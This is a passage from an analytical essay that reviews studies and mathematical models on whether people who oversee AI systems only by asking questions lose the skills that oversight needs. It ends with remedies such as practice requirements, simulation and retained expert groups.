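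The results with AI switched on are also puzzling. Doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, no better than the 28.4% they had achieved before they had AI. Earlier trials had found that AI raises detection by about 8 percentage points. Perhaps the patients or clinics had changed in a way that lowered detection both with and without AI. Another possibility, suggested by Budzyń and colleagues, is that the trials overstated AI's benefit because the doctors working without it had already got worse.

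A longer study found no decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4,712 colonoscopies at one centre over three years, half of them with AI. Without AI, doctors who had started with high detection rates kept improving, and those who had started with low rates didn't change significantly. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, points out that developers of the AI system were on the research team and that the study left out beginners.

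The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence that clinicians become worse at working without AI after using it. Given the longer study and the other explanations, the colonoscopy evidence only weakly supports premise 3.

### Learning a new skill with AI

Randomised trials avoid many of these problems, though most test learning rather than forgetting. In Shen and Tamkin (2026), *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, 52 mostly junior software developers had to write two features using Trio, a Python library that none of them knew. Half had access to an AI assistant that could produce the correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

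The AI users averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the others (p = 0.01). The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill most relevant to oversight. The AI users finished the coding task about two minutes sooner, but that difference could have been due to chance. Since no participant knew Trio beforehand, the trial is evidence of never-skilling rather than of forgetting.

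The averages hide large differences in how people used the assistant. Anthropic, where the research took place, gives the quiz scores for six patterns that the researchers identified from screen recordings:

| How people used the AI | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
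| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% |
| Began with a question or two, then handed over all the writing | 4 | 35% |
| Relied on it to check and fix their code | 4 | 24% |

The 12 people who asked for explanations or about concepts averaged about 69%, slightly above the group without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33%. The two people with the highest scores let the AI write the code and learned by questioning it afterwards. Asking questions may therefore build skill, which would be encouraging for oversight by questions alone.

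But two people is a very small sample, and the seven who asked only about concepts still worked out the code themselves. The lowest-scoring group also asked a lot of questions, but they wanted the assistant to solve their problems and learned little from its answers. An overseer who asks "Is this safe?" and moves on after a "yes" uses AI in a similar way.

The developers also chose how to use the assistant. Better programmers may have been more curious about the code, in which case they would have scored well anyway.

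### A trial with 1,222 people

Skill can seem to fade within minutes. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. Some participants worked through a set of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given it the solutions in advance, so participants could type "answer?" to get the answer. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. The control group worked without AI throughout. Anyone could skip a problem, and pay didn't depend on the number of correct answers.

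| Results on the last three problems | Solved, AI group | Solved, control group | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. It excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but those with AI could pass by copying its answers, so more of the weak participants stayed in the AI group. The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone beforehand, and the gap fell from 17 points to 6.

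The control group had just had more practice, and the AI group was also less willing to try. If the AI group had solved every extra problem it skipped, the gap in each experiment would have shrunk by about half. Adults don't forget fractions in a quarter of an hour, so the gap isn't deskilling in the usual sense. Liu and colleagues suggest that fast answers make unaided work feel harder by comparison. They tested people immediately, so they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or builds up over months.

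Scores again varied with how people used the AI. In the second experiment, those who said they mainly wanted answers from it went on to solve 65% of the problems on their own. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group's 77%. The groups had done about equally well on the test beforehand, but people had again chosen how to use the AI.

One trial did assign people to different kinds of help. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews this trial, which Bastani and colleagues ran with about a thousand high-school mathematics students. Students who practised with an ordinary GPT-4 tutor later scored 17% lower on an exam without it than students who had practised without AI. Those whose tutor gave hints instead of solutions showed no detectable loss. This suggests that the kind of help matters, and that the patterns in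 the other trials don't just reflect who the participants were.

Not every trial finds a loss of skill. Fan also describes a supervised experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, in which access to an AI assistant raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who had the assistant explain concepts, while those who had it write text lost their gains when they had to work without it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports that people with cheap AI help improved less at logic puzzles than people with none, but the difference was not statistically significant.

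Fan concludes that we can't tell from existing data whether AI is eroding skills across the population. The trials are small and mostly involve people who are still learning. Records from AI companies cover millions of conversations, but they don't show what users could do without AI.

### How much practice people lose

Outside an experiment, people who use AI usually still do some of the work. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) asked software developers to compare programming with and without AI. They reported that with AI, they less often stepped through code to find out what it does, broke problems into smaller parts or talked through problems with colleagues. They also reported losing track more often of what their code was supposed to do.

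However, the developers reported almost no change in how much they found and fixed bugs or solved hard problems independently. Judging by these self-reports, Premise 4 seems to hold for some kinds of practice but not others. Several of the activities that declined involve asking questions, either to colleagues or about the code.

People can also use AI without letting it replace their practice. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. According to Fan's summary, signs of reliance on AI predicted smaller skill gains among people who used it as a substitute for practice, but not among those who used it alongside practice. The study was observational, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

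### Whether judging answers is practice

A defender of question-only oversight could reply that judging answers is itself practice. Someone who reviews ten migration plans a day sees far more plans than an engineer who writes one a month, and sees mistakes that the engineer would never make. On this view, overseers swap one kind of practice for another that suits their job better.

Some evidence supports this. The two developers who questioned finished code did very well on the quiz. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026), students who worked with deliberately faulty AI code reported that they had practised reading, tracing and repairing programs, which are the skills an overseer needs. But self-reports are weaker evidence than a test, and about 64% of the students said they understood code better when they had written it themselves.

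Reviewing is also practice only if people do it. In a survey of AI-assisted developers, *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), only 25% said they thoroughly read every line of AI-written code before running it. The figure was about 10% to 13% among those with up to seven years' experience and at least 50% among those with more. So the people with the most to learn from careful reading seem to do it least. This could be inattention or deference, but either could lead to never-skilling, where a beginner never develops the skill at all.

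*Ascertaining Learning* (Osano, 2026) distinguishes easy, limited checks from those that take nearly as much competence as doing the work. This helps explain when reviewing would maintain a skill. The shop owner's comparison of order confirmations with the new database takes little effort, and someone could do it every day for years without learning anything about databases. Tracing what a script does to an order that arrives halfway through copying would exercise most of the engineer's knowledge. So the checks that a non-expert can do most easily are probably the least useful practice.

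Feedback also matters, if Bainbridge was right that people develop knowledge by seeing whether it works. An engineer whose own migration loses orders will hear about it from customers, but an overseer who approves a bad plan may never learn that it failed unless the organisation tells them.

People often cite calculators as a reassuring precedent, because the feared loss of numeracy largely didn't happen. Osano argues that calculators were safe because students learned the basics first and because a calculator can do only a narrow part of mathematics, so students still had to set up problems and construct proofs themselves. AI can attempt these tasks too, so it leaves no part of the work that people have to practise.

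### An experiment on questions

These studies measured whether people could find growths, solve problems, fly an aircraft or recall what they had just learned. None measured whether people asked worse questions after using AI for a while, and the argument against question-only oversight needs that evidence. Shen and Tamkin classified the questions that developers asked during the task, but the quiz afterwards tested their knowledge of Trio. Some pilots' failure to compare their altimeters is suggestive, but it is only analogous to a failure to ask questions.

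None of the question-asking studies described earlier, including Miyake and Norman's, tested whether experts ask worse questions as their knowledge fades.

An experiment could test this directly. Researchers would recruit engineers who already know databases and randomly divide them into three groups for six months:

- One group would plan migrations without AI.
- Another would only question an AI system about its plans and then accept or reject them.
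- The last would do the same, but would have to ask for an explanation of each plan until they could describe how it worked.

Before and after the six months, all the engineers would work without AI to review unfamiliar plans, most with one hidden fault, and write five questions about each. Experts who didn't know which group a question came from would decide whether a truthful answer to it would expose the fault. The engineers would also read truthful replies to a fixed set of good questions and say whether the plan was safe, which would test their judgment separately from their questioning. Finally, they would plan a migration themselves, to show whether their ability to answer had changed.

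Three additions would help separate the four explanations. Warning half the engineers that a plan contains a fault would show how much inattention matters. Telling some that an AI wrote the plan and others that a trainee did would show how much deference matters. A parallel experiment with beginners would test for never-skilling.

The study would have to be large. If six months of question-only work reduced the share of reviews that expose the fault from 60% to 50%, researchers would need about 390 engineers in each group, each doing one review, for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Several reviews per person would reduce that number, but the experiment would still be expensive.

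If the question-only group got worse at both planning migrations and exposing faults, premise 3 would have the direct support it now lacks. If they got worse at planning but their questions stayed just as good, asking would not depend on the skill that fades. If the group that had to ask for explanations kept both abilities, people could maintain their knowledge by asking questions in order to understand.

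## Whether the loss feeds on itself and what could stop it

A six-month experiment could show whether question-only work weakens engineers' skills, but premise 5 is about what happens over many years. Nobody has observed that yet, so researchers use mathematical models of how skill and reliance on AI change together.

Premise 5 can be true even if the loss doesn't feed on itself. When people oversee AI only by asking questions, their skill fades if only answering questions maintains it. If they lose 10% of it each year, they will have less than half left after seven years (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). A feedback loop matters more in mixed arrangements, where people choose how much work to hand over to AI. As they lose skill, they may hand over more work, get less practice and lose more skill, until they only ask questions.

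### How a better checker can weaken its backup

Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model an organisation whose staff look for errors with the help of an automated checker. Verification capacity is people's ability to detect a given kind of error without that help. It follows a simple rule:

capacity next period = surviving share of today's capacity + what new practice and training add

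Practice and training cost money, and the organisation decides how much to pay for. It knows that skill fades, and it bears the full cost of every error it misses, so it has no reason to be careless. The table shows what happens with three different checkers after a long period without failures:

| Automated checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
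|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the best checker keeps so little skill because skill barely improves error detection while the checker works. If its staff became as skilled as staff at the organisation with the least informative checker, they would catch 99.9% of errors instead of 99.3%, by the model's formula. With the least informative checker, the same improvement in skill would raise detection from 53% to 87%.

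Extra skill would help far more when the checker was down, but in this illustration it is down only a fifth of the time. Overall, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors, against 15.0% for the one with the worst, so its choice is reasonable on average. But somebody introducing errors deliberately could wait until the best checker had just failed, when staff would miss 78.5% of them.

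Gan and Gan chose the costs, the rate of skill loss and the quality of the checkers for illustration, so these percentages are not measurements. Their main result also depends on the assumption that human skill and the checker can largely replace each other. If a checker's warnings took expertise to interpret, a better checker could make skill more valuable. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models skill that matters only when the AI fails. In that model too, more reliable AI reduces an organisation's need for human skill and gives people fewer chances to use it.

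Gan and Gan also assume that everyone knows when the checker has failed. The organisation therefore starts rebuilding skill at once, and detection recovers to 71.5% within ten periods. But when an AI system gives a confident wrong answer, nothing alerts staff to the failure. Nobody would start retraining, and staff would go on catching at most 21.5% of the errors.

### How much skill to hold in reserve

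Retraining after a failure comes too late for the decisions that people have to make in the meantime. Suppose an organisation needs a capacity of 1, loses 10% of its capacity each period, and has to wait four periods before new training has any effect. Its existing staff must cover the period when the checker fails and the next three. If they start at 1, their capacity falls to 0.9, then 0.81, then 0.729. To have 1 left at the end, they need a starting capacity S such that:

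S × 0.9³ = 1, so S = 1 / 0.729 ≈ 1.372

The organisation therefore has to keep 37% more capacity than it needs, at a time when the checker works and the extra skill seems wasted. If training took eight periods instead of four, it would have to start with 1/0.9⁷, or about 2.09, times the capacity it needs.

The calculation assumes that nobody gains skill while waiting. If trainees who started earlier add 0.1 each period, a starting capacity of 1 is enough, because 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 = 1. An organisation that can safely wait may need no reserve. The shop owner, for example, could postpone the database migration until the checker was working again.

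### When losing skill leads to more delegation

In Gan and Gan's model, skill settles at whatever level the organisation pays for. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, instead model a learner who does some tasks alone and gives the rest to AI. If the share of tasks given to AI is fixed at p, the learner's skill always settles at the same level, on a scale from 0 to 1:

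skill = (1 − p) / (1 − p + Δp)

Δ measures how quickly unused skill fades compared with how quickly practice builds it. If Δ is 2, a learner who delegates half the tasks ends up with a skill of 0.33, and one who delegates everything ends up with none.

The trap appears if the learner delegates more whenever the AI does better. The learner then ends up either fully skilled and delegating nothing, or unskilled and delegating everything. A small initial difference in skill or reliance can determine which of these happens, and better AI causes more learners to end up unskilled.

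Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, describe a similar trap and put numbers on it. Their equation for skill is:

change in skill = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

H is human skill and D is the share of tasks that people delegate. α is the rate of learning, β is the rate of forgetting, and ε is a small allowance for people who have to learn from nothing. People delegate more when the AI's capability, K, exceeds their own skill, and when others delegate more.

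One of the model's two thresholds is a level of AI capability, about K = 0.85, at which human skill drops sharply. In the simulations, average skill stayed above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, but fell to 0.59 at K = 0.85 and 0.16 at K = 0.90. Park and colleagues estimate K by dividing an AI system's scores on professional tests by those of human experts. By this measure, GPT-4 had reached 0.86 in March 2023.

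The other threshold is in people's own skill and reliance. Once people cross it, they keep delegating more, and their skill falls towards zero. Park and colleagues call this practically irreversible, but they give conflicting recovery times of 77.8 and about 2,000 units of time. Under their equation and their own values, people with no skill who stop using AI completely take about 92 units to reach 0.5. Losing nine-tenths of a skill through full delegation takes about 77 units. So in this model, relearning takes roughly as long as forgetting, and skill stays low mainly because people keep delegating.

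In Park and colleagues' simulation, doing 20% of tasks without AI did not preserve most human ability, though they also claim that it would. The simulated people started with a skill of about 0.8. With K at 0.90, they ended at 0.16 without a practice rule and at 0.31 with the 20% rule, which is 92% higher but still well under half of their starting skill. Even a 40% rule left them at 0.53.

### Which results rest on data

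The best-supported part of these models is that unused skills fade. Gan and Gan cite research showing that skills fade faster for mental tasks and tasks that require accuracy than for physical ones. The thresholds and traps, by contrast, follow from the models' equations. Huang and Vishnoi present their model as qualitative, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that current evidence supports their rates of forgetting but not their thresholds.

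Even those rates are uncertain. Park and colleagues fitted each one to a single observed decline, so the equation would have matched a decline of any size. For medicine they used the Polish colonoscopy study, where the fall in detection may have had other causes. For education they used the trial of GPT-4 tutors for high-school students, which showed students failing to learn material rather than forgetting it.

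They also fitted the model to mathematics scores from 15 countries, using internet adoption as a stand-in for delegation. The fit was close, but they concede that it cannot establish what caused the scores to change. Premise 5 is therefore plausible as a claim about gradual loss through disuse, but the self-reinforcing collapse is still a hypothesis.

### If asking questions counted as practice

In the basic versions of these models, a task that somebody delegates provides no practice. But questioning an AI system's answer might exercise some of the same skill as working it out. Suppose that people delegate every task and question every answer, and that this gives them some fraction of the practice they would get from doing the work. With the learning and forgetting rates that Park and colleagues use (0.05 and 0.03), their equation would then give these results:

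| Practice from questioning, compared with doing the task | Long-run skill, out of 1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 25% | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.41 |
| 75% | 0.80 |

Questioning keeps most of the skill if it provides three-quarters of the practice, but almost none if it provides only a quarter. In Gan and Gan's illustration, questioning would similarly have to build about three-quarters as much skill as doing all the routine work for staff with no other training to catch half of all errors without the checker.

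*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) models a population in which people copy whichever way of working seems to give better results. In the model, the whole population can get stuck with heavy AI use and low skill, even if AI later becomes less useful. In the simpler version, with the values from the paper's main example, this can't happen if constant AI users keep at least 73% of full skill.

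Huang and Vishnoi also consider a learner who studies the AI's answers. This learner keeps some skill even when delegating everything, but always less than the AI has. This is a problem for oversight because someone who learns only from an AI system may learn its mistakes too.

Nobody has measured how much practice people get from asking questions. Two programmers did very well on a quiz after asking questions about finished code, which suggests that it could be a lot, but asking a question like "Is this safe?" probably provides almost none.

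### Rules that require practice

Some professions already require recent practice. As Gan and Gan describe, a licensed reactor operator in the United States must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. Operators who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. All licensed operators also take an operating test every year. Airline pilots must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days.

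Some evidence suggests that recent practice matters. In a study of 126 airline pilots, recent flying was a better predictor than total experience of how well they handled a manual approach. But a rule has to require the right kind of practice. Three takeoffs and landings would not necessarily give pilots practice at navigating without the computer, which was the main weakness of the pilots in the Boeing 747 simulator.

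Somebody also has to check that the practice happens. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly manually more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency was in a poor position to know how often pilots did so.

Gan and Gan suggest combining a minimum amount of unaided checking with regular tests in which staff look for planted errors. The tests would have to be large. In their illustration, 100 faulty and 100 sound cases would be too few to detect the skill that staff lose in one period without practice. Requiring staff to be able to catch at least half of all errors unaided would raise costs by about 15% for the organisation with the best checker. It would not raise costs for the other two organisations, because they already keep enough skill.

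### Answering before the AI does

Overseers could also write down their own answer before reading the AI's. In experiments that Frigerio and colleagues cite, people learned when an AI system gave them explanations but left the decision to them. When it recommended a decision, they made better immediate choices but learned less. An engineer who has sketched a migration can also compare the AI's plan with the sketch and ask about the differences.

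This takes time, and people in a hurry may write down a token guess. Like practice rules, it also gives up pure question-only oversight.

### Simulation

People can practise without doing the real work. Gan and Gan cite a review that found simulation combined with deliberate practice taught specific medical skills better than traditional clinical training. Reactor operators rehearse certain abnormal events every year, using a simulator where necessary. A shop could have its engineers migrate a copy of the database while a program places and cancels orders.

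However, somebody has to decide which faults to simulate. Practising a few familiar faults may not prepare people for others, as the pilots' difficulties with failed instruments suggest. The people who design the exercises therefore need up-to-date knowledge of the field, and they can't get all of it from the exercises.

### A small group of practising experts

Not everyone has to keep every skill. In the model by Frigerio and colleagues, the population can split into highly skilled people who work unaided and others who depend on AI, if people stick with one way of working for long enough. The researchers treat this split as a risk, but an organisation could create one deliberately to keep some experts. The split also makes it less likely that everyone gets stuck depending on AI, because people who are good at unaided work still benefit from it.

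At the shop, a few engineers could plan some migrations themselves, write the requirements that other people check at random, and design the simulations. They couldn't examine thousands of AI-written plans, so they would have to choose which ones to read. They would also need successors, and if training an engineer takes four years, the shop has to start at least four years before the last expert retires.

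### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Gan and Gan point out that the Act doesn't specify how those people should maintain their competence once AI does the routine work, or how to verify that they could manage without an automated component. A hospital could therefore appoint a skilled overseer who then loses that skill on the job.

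Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) say in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that overseers can intervene only if they understand enough to recognise when they need to. They warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real power to do so. An overseer who has the authority to stop a system but no longer recognises its errors would be in a similar position.

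### Skills that society has let go

A defender of question-only oversight can reply that people have given up many skills without disaster. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' problem-solving. Few people now think writing weakened people's minds, though Plato feared it would. Another review covering more than 400,000 older adults found a lower risk of cognitive impairment among those who used technology. That result doesn't show that they kept any particular skill, and healthier people may use more technology.

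Margondai and colleagues consider it an open question whether generative AI will be different. Like Osano, Park and colleagues think calculators are safe because their scope is narrow. They assume that calculators cover 1% of mental tasks and AI covers 80%, but these are rough guesses.

Losing a skill is fairly safe if people can still tell whether the tool has worked. Most drivers can't repair an engine, but they notice when the car won't start, and they can take it to a mechanic who still has the skill. It also helps if mistakes do little harm and people have time to relearn the skill.

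The shop's engineers could safely forget the commands for copying a database, because comparing the order confirmations with the new database would still reveal any missing orders. But they would need to remember that this comparison can miss cancellations, or the shop might send out orders that customers had cancelled.
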